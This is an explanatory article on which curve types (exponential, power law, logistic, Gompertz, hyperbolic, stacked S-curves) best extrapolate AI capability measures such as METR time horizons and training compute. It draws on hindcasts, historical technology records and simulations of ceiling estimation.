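# Which curves best extrapolate AI capability trends: the evidence from technology forecasts tested on later data

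## What is being extrapolated, and how a forecast is tested

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to later dates. Engineers and economists have long applied it to trends such as the price of solar panels, the speed of computers and the spread of telephones. More recently, researchers have used it to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of the method and notes that no technology forecasting technique is generally accepted as the best, and that an extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster picks a suitable curve.

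A curve's functional form is its general type, apart from the particular numbers estimated for it. A quantity that doubles every year follows an exponential, while one that starts out the same way and then levels off at a ceiling follows an S-curve. Suppose something is at 1% of its eventual ceiling and doubling every year. The data so far would not distinguish the two forms, but ten years later the S-curve has nearly flattened while the exponential has reached about ten times the ceiling. Measuring the past more carefully does little to settle such a disagreement, but it can help to check how well each form has predicted data that came after the fit.

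### The series that AI forecasters extend

The most familiar series are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right, so it cannot pass 100%. The usable range is often narrower, because guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns about 25% and faulty questions lower the highest achievable score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the error rate at 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and rescales the scores to allow for it. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best scores approach the maximum and the test stops separating better models from worse ones.

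In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no top score, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a time horizon of two hours therefore has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The system itself may not work for two hours, since systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

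This definition sets no upper limit on the time horizon, but METR can only measure horizons as long as its tasks allow. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, it also reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

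Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to cover a longer span than any single benchmark can. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score, using a method introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the index came out, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's own figure.

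Unlike the other measures, training compute is an input to a model and does not directly measure its ability. It is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model at the scale of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Again, the definition sets no maximum, but money, chips and time limit compute in practice. For instance, Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027.

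### Logarithmic scales

Time horizon and training compute grow by multiplication, so forecasters usually plot them on a logarithmic (log) scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year goes from 1 to 5, 25 and 125. On an ordinary axis, the yearly steps are 4, 20 and 100, so the early years look like a flat line along the bottom. The base-10 logarithms of the same numbers are 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1. These rise in equal steps, so the exponential becomes a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate.

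An error that multiplies every value by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Uneven errors are more worrying because they do change the slope. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20% and those of older ones by less.

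A log scale also treats equal ratios as equal progress, which they may not be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress could appear to accelerate as successive models pass through the easier range, even without a matching jump in ability.

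The name of a curve therefore means little unless the reader knows what is on the axis. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, with ten points worth the same anywhere on the scale, so a straight line in ECI points is the counterpart of an exponential in time-horizon hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes logarithms of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so an "exponential" in that analysis is an exponential of an exponential in actual hours.

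### Why a good fit is weak evidence

An in-sample comparison scores a curve on the same data used to fit it. An out-of-sample test scores it only on other data, which for a forecast should mean later data. The two scores can differ greatly because, as the University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains, a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit every past point exactly, including the noise.

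Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, retells how the economist Milton Friedman built a statistical model in 1945 to predict how long turbine-blade alloys would last at high temperature. The model fitted the existing records very well, and Friedman used it to recommend two new alloys with predicted lifetimes of several hundred hours. When a laboratory at MIT tested them, each broke in less than four hours.

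One story proves little, but the surveys that Armstrong collected support the same conclusion. Pant and Starbuck ranked 13 forecasting methods on 1,001 series, once by how well they fitted the past and once by how well they forecast. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49 for forecasts one period ahead and only 0.2 for forecasts six periods ahead. A good fit is therefore some evidence that a method will forecast well, but the evidence is weaker for longer forecasts, and AI forecasts often look years ahead. METR defends its exponential trend in the time horizon partly on the ground that it fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola does. This in-sample fit is a fair reason to reject curves that cannot describe the past, but a much weaker reason to trust the exponential for several more years.

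### A hindcast on eight points

Forecasters can test a method without waiting for the future by running a hindcast. They make a forecast as if from a past date, using only data available then, and compare it with what followed. The past date is called the forecast origin. The time from the origin to the date being predicted is the forecast horizon, which is unrelated to METR's time horizon.

Here is a made-up series with one value a year: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 28, 44, 60. It doubles every year up to the fifth value and then slows. To test an exponential on it, hide everything after year 4. The visible values have grown by a factor of 2 a year, so the forecast for year 5 is 16, which is correct. Now reveal year 5, fit again and forecast year 6. The growth factor is still 2, the forecast is 32, and the outcome is 28. Reveal that value as well and the average growth factor since year 1 drops to 1.95,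 and so on to the end. Because the visible stretch grows by one point each time, statisticians call this an expanding window. (For simplicity the fit here uses only the first and last visible values. In practice one would use them all.)

| Last visible year | Year forecast | Exponential | "No change" | Outcome | Log error, exponential | Log error, "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
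| 5 | 6 | 32 | 16 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 7 | 54.5 | 28 | 44 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 8 | 82.7 | 44 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

At the end of year 5, the exponential fits all the data so far perfectly, but its forecasts are about to go wrong. The size of the error depends on the forecast horizon. All the forecasts in the table are for one year ahead. From year 4, the same curve would have put year 8 at 128, more than double the outcome, so results at different horizons belong in separate columns. Epoch AI follows this procedure with real AI series. It starts from at least four or five data points and scores each curve on the next model release and on all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the 6-month window in advance as its main test.

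The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin gets into the fit. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, warn that this happens easily with time series, for example when an analyst smooths the whole series before splitting it. AI data have a similar problem because Epoch AI estimates all ECI values jointly, so new results can slightly shift an old model's score. A test that uses today's ECI values for 2024 is out-of-sample, but it is not quite a hindcast, since nobody in 2024 had those exact numbers. Short records are the other difficulty. Eight points gave four forecasts, which provide rather less than four independent pieces of evidence because they share most of their data.

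### Error measures and baselines

The log error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, and the absolute log error ignores its sign. An absolute log error of 0.69 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two. The last exponential forecast in the table has an absolute log error of 0.32, so it was off by a factor of 1.38.

Percentage error is the forecast's error divided by the outcome. The same forecast was 38% too high. This measure is easier to understand, but it treats high and low forecasts unequally. If the outcome is 60, a forecast of 120 is off by 100% and a forecast of 30 by only 50%, though each is wrong by a factor of two. As Armstrong points out, the measure favours low forecasts, which is a problem for series that grow fast.

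The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss. The exponential's RMSE over the four forecasts is 12.7, in the units of the series, and the final year alone accounts for about four-fifths of the total squared error. A "no change" forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one, has a similar RMSE of 13.4. The exponential does much better by average log error, at 0.17 against 0.50. The choice of measure can determine which forecast ranks first, and Armstrong advises against using RMSE to compare accuracy across different series. This objection is much weaker when the series is already in logarithms, as the time horizon is in Epoch AI's tests, because the squared misses are then squared log errors.

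All of these score a single best guess. Forecasts given as ranges also need a check on calibration, which means that outcomes fall inside the ranges as often as the stated probabilities imply. If only five of a forecaster's ten 80% ranges contain the outcome, the coverage is 50% and the ranges were too narrow.

An error figure means little without a baseline to compare it with. In 1884 a US Army sergeant, J. P. Finley, forecast tornadoes and was right 98.2% of the time. Armstrong observes that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.5% of the time. It would also have missed every tornado, so the baseline is not always the more useful forecast. For time series the usual baseline is "no change". Schnaars compared it with five other extrapolation methods on 98 yearly series of consumer-product sales, up to five years ahead, and none of the five was more accurate. Hewamalage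 and colleagues explain that this can happen when each value in a series is a random move from the last one. "No change" is then the best possible forecast, and any method that beats it does so by luck.

In the made-up series, the exponential is much more accurate than the baseline at first but no better by the last row. For AI measures that rise every few months, beating a "no change" forecast is too easy a test. A curve that bends should also have to beat a forecast that simply continues the recent rate.

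### Cost, performance and adoption

AI series are short, so much of the evidence about functional forms has to come from older technologies. Their historical records track cost, technical performance or adoption, which researchers also call diffusion, and people arguing about S-curves often switch between these kinds of record. Solar power has all three. The price of a panel per watt measures cost, the share of incoming sunlight that a panel turns into electricity measures technical performance, and the share of households with rooftop panels measures adoption.

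The share of households that own a product cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster knows before seeing any data that adoption has a ceiling. Adoption grows slowly while few people know the product, fastest around the middle, and slowly again as fewer households are left to buy it. The level of the ceiling can still be hard to guess, since many products stop well short of 100%, and the count of units sold can keep rising if people buy a second one.

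Unlike adoption, cost need not level off. A price can keep halving without reaching zero, so on a log scale it can fall in a straight line indefinitely, though materials and labour may set a floor. Whether performance has a limit depends on the measure. An efficiency cannot exceed 100%, and physics often sets a lower maximum, but calculations per second and operations per dollar have no built-in maximum. When one design reaches a physical limit, another may improve the measure further. An S-curve's success in predicting the spread of refrigerators is therefore poor evidence that computing speed will soon level off.

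Training compute and the time horizon look most like open-ended performance records. A benchmark score also measures performance, but it grows the way adoption does, because the test has a fixed number of questions and each one solved leaves fewer to solve. This limit in the test will make the score follow something like an S-curve even if progress in the underlying ability never slows.

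## The candidate curves and what each assumes

In the formulas below, Y is the quantity to forecast, t is time in years, ln is the natural logarithm and e, about 2.72, is its base. A curve's growth rate is (dY/dt)/Y, the speed at which Y changes, as a share of its current value. The candidate curves differ mainly in how this rate changes over time.

### Exponentials

On an exponential the growth rate is a constant, k:

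dY/dt = kY, so Y = Y₀e^(kt)

Here Y₀ is the value at time zero. The quantity doubles every 0.69/k years (0.69 is ln 2), so at a growth rate of 0.35 a year it doubles every two years. A falling cost C has the same form with a minus sign, C = C₀e^(−mt). Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls exponentially with time.

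Exponential growth arises when each gain is proportional to what is already there, as when animals in a growing population each leave about the same number of offspring. An engineering team can produce it by finding improvements of a similar percentage at regular intervals. *Accelerator Science and Technology Breakthroughs, Achievements and Lessons from the Tevatron* (2011) explains the progress of the Tevatron, an American particle collider, in this way. From 2002 to 2007 its luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it produced, grew by a factor of e about every 2 years. After that, the same growth would have taken 8.6 years. Other colliders slowed similarly once their engineers had tried all the available ideas. The exponential formula has no term for running out of ideas, so the curve will pass any limit if extended far enough.

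### Power laws in time and in cumulative production

A power law in time is Y = at^b. Y has no ceiling, but its growth rate, b/t, falls as time passes. With b = 3, the rate is 30% a year in year 10 and 15% in year 20. Y rises eightfold between those two years, then takes another 20 years to rise eightfold again.

A power law in time results when progress makes further progress somewhat harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses a standard equation from economics, dY/dt = kY^r, in which r sets how strongly the current level, Y, feeds back into growth. At r = 1 the curve is exponential. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling Y less than doubles the speed of progress, and the curve is a power law. To use a power law, the forecaster must decide when year zero was, and a different choice changes the forecast. Moving the start date of an exponential only changes the starting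 value, Y₀.

The better-known power law replaces time with cumulative production, X, the total number of units ever made:

C = aX^(−w)

Theodore Wright found this relationship in aircraft manufacturing in 1936. If w is 0.32, the cost per unit falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's explanation, summarised in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), is that workers gain experience with the process and materials and get better tools. Another proposal, Goddard's law, uses annual production instead of cumulative production and attributes falling costs to economies of scale.

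*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that Moore's and Wright's laws explain progress differently. Cost depends only on the date under Moore's law, whereas under Wright's law it depends on effort, for which cumulative production is a proxy. Under Wright's law, then, a government that buys more solar panels makes later panels cheaper. The historical record usually cannot show which law is right.

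### Why Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart

The economist Devendra Sahal found the reason. Suppose that cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially:

C = C₀e^(−mt) and X = X₀e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level, t = ln(X/X₀)/g. Putting that into the first equation removes time altogether:

C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. If cost halves every six years and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls 21% with each doubling of cumulative production. Both laws then fit the data equally well and make the same forecast as long as production keeps growing at that rate.

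Nagy and colleagues checked the argument on 62 technologies. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found the same relationship and helps explain why it is so common. When yearly production grows exponentially with some noise, cumulative production also grows exponentially, and more smoothly.

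The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. In the example above, suppose cumulative production starts doubling every four years instead of every two. Moore's law then predicts that in twelve years the cost will be a quarter of its present level, while Wright's law predicts half. If yearly production stops growing, cumulative production rises in a straight line, and Wright's law predicts that cost will fall as a power law in time.

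Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so any measure that follows a power law in compute will also look exponential in time. A forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly has to choose between a power law in compute and an exponential in time, and past data give little help in choosing.

### S-curves with a single ceiling

The logistic curve adds a ceiling, L:

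dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/L), so Y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

While Y is far below the ceiling, L, the logistic curve is almost exponential, with a growth rate close to k, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows. The growth rate then shrinks in proportion to the gap between Y and L, reaching k/2 at the inflection point, t₀, where Y is half of L. The curve is symmetric around t₀ and takes 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of L.

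The usual mechanism for adoption is word of mouth. The Bass model, common in marketing research, is dY/dt = (p + qY/L)(L − Y), where L − Y is the number of people who have not yet adopted the product, p measures outside influences such as advertising, and q measures imitation of earlier buyers. Without advertising (p = 0), the model is exactly a logistic with k = q. The case for a logistic is weaker when Y measures technical performance. A design may approach a physical limit, but there is no pool of remaining buyers to explain why the slowdown should mirror the speed-up. Even for adoption, Wagenvoort (2026) notes in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, deriving a specific curve from the underlying social and economic processes is an unsolved problem.

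The Gompertz curve drops the symmetry:

dY/dt = kY ln(L/Y), so Y = Le^(−e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The Gompertz curve's percentage growth rate is 4.6k when Y is at 1% of the ceiling, 2.3k at 10% and 0.69k at 50%. Because this rate falls from the start, the curve has no period of steady exponential growth. Its inflection point comes early, at 37% of the ceiling, and a long approach to the ceiling follows. Benjamin Gompertz published the curve in 1825 to describe human mortality, and Pierre-François Verhulst developed the logistic in 1838 to describe population growth.

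The Bertalanffy-Richards curve covers both cases with one more parameter, b:

dY/dt = kY[1 − (Y/L)^b], so Y = L/(1 + e^(−bk(t − t₀)))^(1/b)

Setting b = 1 gives the logistic. As b approaches zero with bk held constant, the curve approaches the Gompertz. In general, the inflection point lies at (1 + b)^(−1/b) times the ceiling.

The choice of curve strongly affects the forecast ceiling. If Y is 40 when growth is fastest, the ceiling is 80 under a logistic, 86 under a Bertalanffy-Richards curve with b = 2/3, and 109 under a Gompertz. Wagenvoort warns that such curves can fit the same history about equally well and still give very different forecasts. Estimating b from the data avoids choosing a shape in advance, but with a short record the extra parameter may fit noise.

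### Faster than exponential

If r is greater than 1 in the equation dY/dt = kY^r, doubling Y more than doubles the speed of progress. With r = 2 the solution is a hyperbola:

Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a definite date, called a singularity.

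Hyperbolic growth comes from a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Ord applies this to AI systems that do AI research, where better AI adds research labour, which produces better AI. Two things weaken the loop: extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and good ideas get harder to find. In the simplest version, with a fixed supply of computing hardware, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β.

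Some curves grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. If dY/dt = Y ln Y, then Y = Y₀^(e^t), a double exponential, whose growth rate itself rises exponentially. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms over 800 years, considers a double exponential and a milder form, Y = e^(c(t − t₀)²), whose growth rate rises linearly.

Ord argues that for AI research, the choice between these forms depends on how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If building each new system always takes at least a month, progress can become extremely fast but cannot reach infinity in finite time. A singularity requires that delay to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord expects some limit to stop the real process before a singularity in any case, and thinks a hyperbola may describe a limited stretch of growth. An exponential would also hold only for a limited stretch, though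 a hyperbola probably stops being accurate sooner.

### Steps and waits

All these curves are smooth, but the best available technology often improves in jumps. If every jump multiplies performance by s and N(t) counts the jumps so far, then

Y = Y₀s^N(t)

The growth rate is zero between jumps. If the average wait is W years, Y still grows exponentially over the long run, at an average rate of (ln s)/W. But over a few months, "no change" is usually the correct forecast. The Step And Wait model from marketing research is one version of this idea.

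The transistor density of computer chips has risen in fairly gradual steps. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) used data from Fairchild and Intel to calculate the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves of progress. In each one, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They suggest that density paused because manufacturers needed time to earn money from one generation of chips before paying for the next.

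### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Burg and Ausubel describe each wave as a logistic and the whole record as their sum. To see how such stacked logistics can produce an exponential, number the components i and give them all the same k. Let each ceiling be r times the last, and let each component start D years after the one before:

S(t) = the sum over all i of Lᵢ/(1 + e^(−k(t − tᵢ))), with Lᵢ = L₀rⁱ and tᵢ = t₀ + iD

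Now move forward by D years. Each component is exactly as far along its own curve as its predecessor was D years ago, and its ceiling is r times as high. Every term in the sum has therefore been replaced by one r times as large, so

S(t + D) = rS(t)

The total grows by a factor of r every D years, an average growth rate of ln r/D.

The sum is finite only if each component rises faster than the total does, which requires k > (ln r)/D. A logistic is never quite zero, so every future component already adds a little to the sum. Each successive component has a ceiling r times as high, but its rise comes D years later, which divides its present contribution by e^(kD). The contributions therefore shrink towards zero only if e^(kD) is greater than r.

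If r = 10 and D = 4, the total grows tenfold every four years, or about 78% a year, and doubles every 1.2 years (4 × ln 2/ln 10). Each component needs a k above 0.58. With k = 1.5, a component takes about three years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and the total's growth over a single year varies between about 47% and 117%, depending on how far along the current component is.

The formula also roughly holds for Burg and Ausubel's chips. From 1972 to 2008 the midpoints of their waves were nine years apart on average, and each wave raised density about tenfold. This implies a doubling every 33 months, the same as they got by fitting a plain exponential to the data from 1973 on. Their six waves fit the past better than the exponential does, even after a statistical penalty for the extra parameters, but the fit gives no date for a seventh wave.

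This derivation does not explain why technologies grow exponentially. It assumes that the ceilings rise by a constant factor at regular intervals, which is already exponential growth in another form. What it does show is that finding an S-curve in every generation of a technology is no evidence that the overall trend is about to flatten. (Some AI forecasts multiply S-curves together instead of adding them.)

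### When no new component arrives

Now suppose, with the same numbers, that the sequence ends with a component that has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches its midpoint in year 12.

| Year | Total if new components keep arriving | Total if none follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 155 | 154 |
| 12 | 636 | 611 |
| 14 | 1,551 | 1,064 |
| 16 | 6,362 | 1,109 |
| 20 | 63,622 | 1,111 |

In year 12 the two totals differ by only 4%, which would be hard to detect in real data. By year 16 they differ by a factor of almost six, and by year 20 by a factor of 57. Recent growth wouldn't help a forecaster predict this gap either, because in the two years before year 12 the series that later falls behind grows fourfold, faster than its long-run average of 3.2-fold.

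A forecaster could just as easily make the opposite mistake and take an ordinary lull for the start of a plateau, because the series that never ends grows only 2.4-fold between years 12 and 14. To tell the two cases apart, the forecaster would need to know about the next technology, for example that a working prototype exists.

A fitted sum of logistics contains only the waves that the analyst puts in, so it always levels off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted one to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and checked it against counts of AI papers. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation. The model cannot predict such an innovation, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumption that none will occur. Counts of systems and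 papers also measure activity in the field, which may not grow at the same rate as AI capabilities.

### Envelopes

An envelope is the overall curve traced over a succession of S-curves. By the 1970s, technology forecasters were extending envelopes as a method in its own right. The method is attractive because forecasters don't have to name the next technology, only assume that one will arrive in time to continue the curve.

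A famous case is the Livingston curve, which shows the energy of particle accelerators since 1930. *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2009) describes how each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and another type took over. The envelope of these curves was itself exponential, rising by a factor of ten billion in 60 years. *Collider Experiment* lists some of the ideas that kept the growth going: a new way to focus the beam in the 1950s, colliding two beams in the 1960s, and superconducting magnets in the 1970s and 1980s.

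New accelerator designs then stopped arriving in time to sustain the trend. According to *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014), collision energy grew about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s and has grown much more slowly since. Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev write in *Muon Collider* (2026) that established designs have largely exhausted their potential since the Large Hadron Collider. Electrons radiate away too much energy in a ring, while proton machines need ever larger tunnels and stronger magnets. They propose a collider for muons, heavier relatives of the electron, which might be ready around the middle of the century. A forecaster who extended the Livingston curve in 1990 would have been wrong despite six decades of supporting data.

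Successful envelopes may also be easier to find than failed ones. Ekers cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who saw three possible outcomes when exponential growth in a field reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a new technology or a reorganisation starts another period of growth. Ekers draws the rather simplified conclusion that all currently active fields must still be growing exponentially, since the others have died. If so, a survey of active fields will make exponential envelopes look more dependable than they are.

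An envelope can also be S-shaped. Burg and Ausubel fitted a single S-curve through the inflection points of their six chip waves and projected that density would level off after one or two more waves. They call this a speculative leap, and the fit rests on only six points.

### Why "every exponential ends as an S-curve" gives no date

The common objection that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve is almost certainly right for physical quantities, but it doesn't help predict when growth will slow. For a logistic curve with present level Y₀, ceiling L and initial growth rate k, the inflection point is ln(L/Y₀ − 1)/k years away. If the quantity now doubles every year, that is about 7 years for a ceiling 100 times the present level, 13 years for 10,000 times and 20 years for a million times. Today's growth rate is within 1% of k in all three cases, so the data so far look practically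 the same.

Predicting when growth will slow requires separate evidence about the ceiling, and that evidence often gives only an upper limit. In 1963 Price argued that science could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price* records his conclusion that the limit was less than a century away. His argument about the ceiling is sound, but it was consistent with growth slowing in either 1970 or 2050.

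Until there is better evidence about the ceiling, an exponential can be a reasonable model for the near future if the forecaster says how far ahead it should apply. Using an S-curve does not remove the uncertainty if its ceiling is a guess.

The table lists what a forecaster must estimate for each curve and where the curve eventually leads.

| Curve | Free parameters | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
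| Exponential | 2: starting level, growth rate | Grows forever at a constant percentage rate; a cost falls towards zero |
| Power law in time | 2: scale, exponent (3 if year zero is unknown) | Grows forever at a falling percentage rate |
| Power law in cumulative production | 2: scale, exponent, plus a forecast of production | Cost falls towards zero, at a speed set by production |
| Logistic | 3: ceiling, growth rate, inflection date | Levels off; fastest growth at 50% of the ceiling |
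| Gompertz | 3: ceiling, growth rate, inflection date | Levels off slowly; fastest growth at 37% of the ceiling |
| Bertalanffy-Richards | 4: ceiling, growth rate, position in time, b | Levels off; b sets where growth is fastest |
| Hyperbolic | 3: starting level, k, r (2 if r is fixed) | Reaches infinity on a definite date |
| Double exponential | 3: scale, plus the initial size and growth of the exponent | Grows forever at a rising percentage rate, with no singularity |
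| Steps and waits | 3: starting level, average step, average wait | Flat between jumps; exponential on average if jumps continue |
| Sum of n logistics | 3n: a ceiling, growth rate and midpoint for each | Levels off at the sum of the ceilings |
| Endless regular series of logistics | 5: first ceiling, first midpoint, k, r, D | Exponential on average, growing by a factor of r every D years |

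## Simulations: what early data can reveal about a ceiling

A forecaster who fits an S-curve without outside evidence about its ceiling has to estimate the ceiling from the data. While the technology is still growing, nobody can check that estimate against the true ceiling, so researchers use simulations. They choose a ceiling, generate points along the curve, add random noise, hide everything after a certain date, and see what ceiling a standard fit to the remaining points gives.

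### Many ceilings fit the same early data

In early data, the only trace of a ceiling is a slight fall in the growth rate. At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic still grows at 95% of its initial rate. While Y is this small, the curve is very nearly

Y ≈ Le^(k(t − t₀)) = Le^(−kt₀) × e^(kt)

A forecaster can therefore estimate k and the combined quantity Le^(−kt₀), but not L and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling L and moving the inflection point t₀ later by 0.69/k years leaves the combined quantity unchanged.

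The four curves below all have k = 0.3 and the same Le^(−kt₀). The true curve has a ceiling of 10,000 and reaches 5% of it by the last observation.

| Ceiling | Years from last observation to inflection | Value 10 years before last observation | Value at last observation | Value 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 26.1 | 476 | 4,885 |
| 10,000 (true) | 9.8 | 26.1 | 500 | 9,550 |
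| 20,000 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 513 | 18,278 |
| None (exponential) | never | 26.2 | 526 | 212,331 |

If noise moves each observation by about 10%, the typical error in the last one is about 50, roughly twice the gap between the true curve and the exponential. Older observations add little because the two curves are closer together at earlier dates. Even with 50 yearly observations, the typical error in an estimate of 1/L is nearly twice its true value, so the data cannot rule out zero, which would mean no ceiling.

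Wagenvoort plots how well each pair of L and t₀ fits data of this kind. When the data stop at about 10% of the ceiling, the best pairs form a long, flat ridge, meaning that very different pairs fit about equally well. When the data reach about 75% of the ceiling, the fit has a much sharper optimum near the true values.

Some kinds of noise can hide the bend until the inflection point. *Distinguishing logistic curves* compares the logistic 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x) up to the logistic's midpoint at x = 0. Over that range the two never differ by more than 2% of the ceiling, but at x = 3 the logistic is at 0.95 and the exponential at 4.0. Errors of a fixed size, say 3% of the ceiling, would easily hide the early difference. If the errors are proportional to the level, a long enough record might reveal it, because at x = −4 the exponential is nearly 80% higher than the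 logistic.

### Ten thousand simulated series

Wagenvoort's Oxford thesis measures how far off estimates of the ceiling are. The main experiment uses 10,000 simulated series of 50 yearly points, with a ceiling of L = 10,000, a growth rate of k = 0.3 and a noise level of 0.1, which moves early points by about 10%. The series stop at levels ranging from 1% to 95% of the ceiling, and Wagenvoort fits a logistic to each in two ways.

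One method fits a straight line to transformed data. With the correct ceiling L, the Fisher-Pry transform, −ln(L/Y − 1), turns a logistic curve into the straight line k(t − t₀), so the program searches for the ceiling that brings the transformed data closest to a line. This suits the simulated data, whose noise is constant on the transformed scale. The other method, ordinary nonlinear least squares, minimises the squared errors in the original units. It gives an error of 50 the same weight whether the curve is at 100 or at 5,000, which is wrong for these data.

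These were the results for series that stop at 5% of the ceiling:

| | Regression on transformed data | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the ceiling | 0.4L | 0.7L |
| Middle half of the estimates | 0.2L to 0.55L | 0.2L to 20L |
| Median error in the inflection date | 3 years too early | 1 year too early |

The regressions misdate the inflection point because they misestimate the ceiling. On the flat ridge, multiplying the ceiling by 0.4 moves the inflection point about three years earlier (ln(0.4)/0.3 ≈ −3). The typical regression puts it seven years after the last observation, instead of the true ten. Its forecast follows the true curve until about 20% of the ceiling and then falls behind.

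Nonlinear least squares has the better median but is far less reliable. A few of its fits give ceilings as high as 50L, so the average forecast is much too high even though the median is too low. Someone with a single real series can't tell whether their forecast is too high or too low.

Both methods' median estimates of the ceiling were too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. The growth rate is much easier to estimate, since it depends on the slope of the data so far. The regression's median estimate of k was within 1% of the true value at every stage, and its estimate of the noise level was about as accurate. Wagenvoort suggests that underestimated ceilings help explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

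### Does the bias come from the data or from the fit?

Wagenvoort concludes that the bias comes from the geometry of S-curves, because it also appears with other types of noise and with a Gompertz curve. With the Gompertz curve, the bias mostly disappears once the data reach 20% of the ceiling. One result in the thesis is evidence against this conclusion: with multiplicative noise, where every observation is off by a random percentage, a noise level of 0.1 gave nearly unbiased ceiling estimates even at early stages. Wagenvoort had to raise the noise level to 0.25 to produce a comparable bias.

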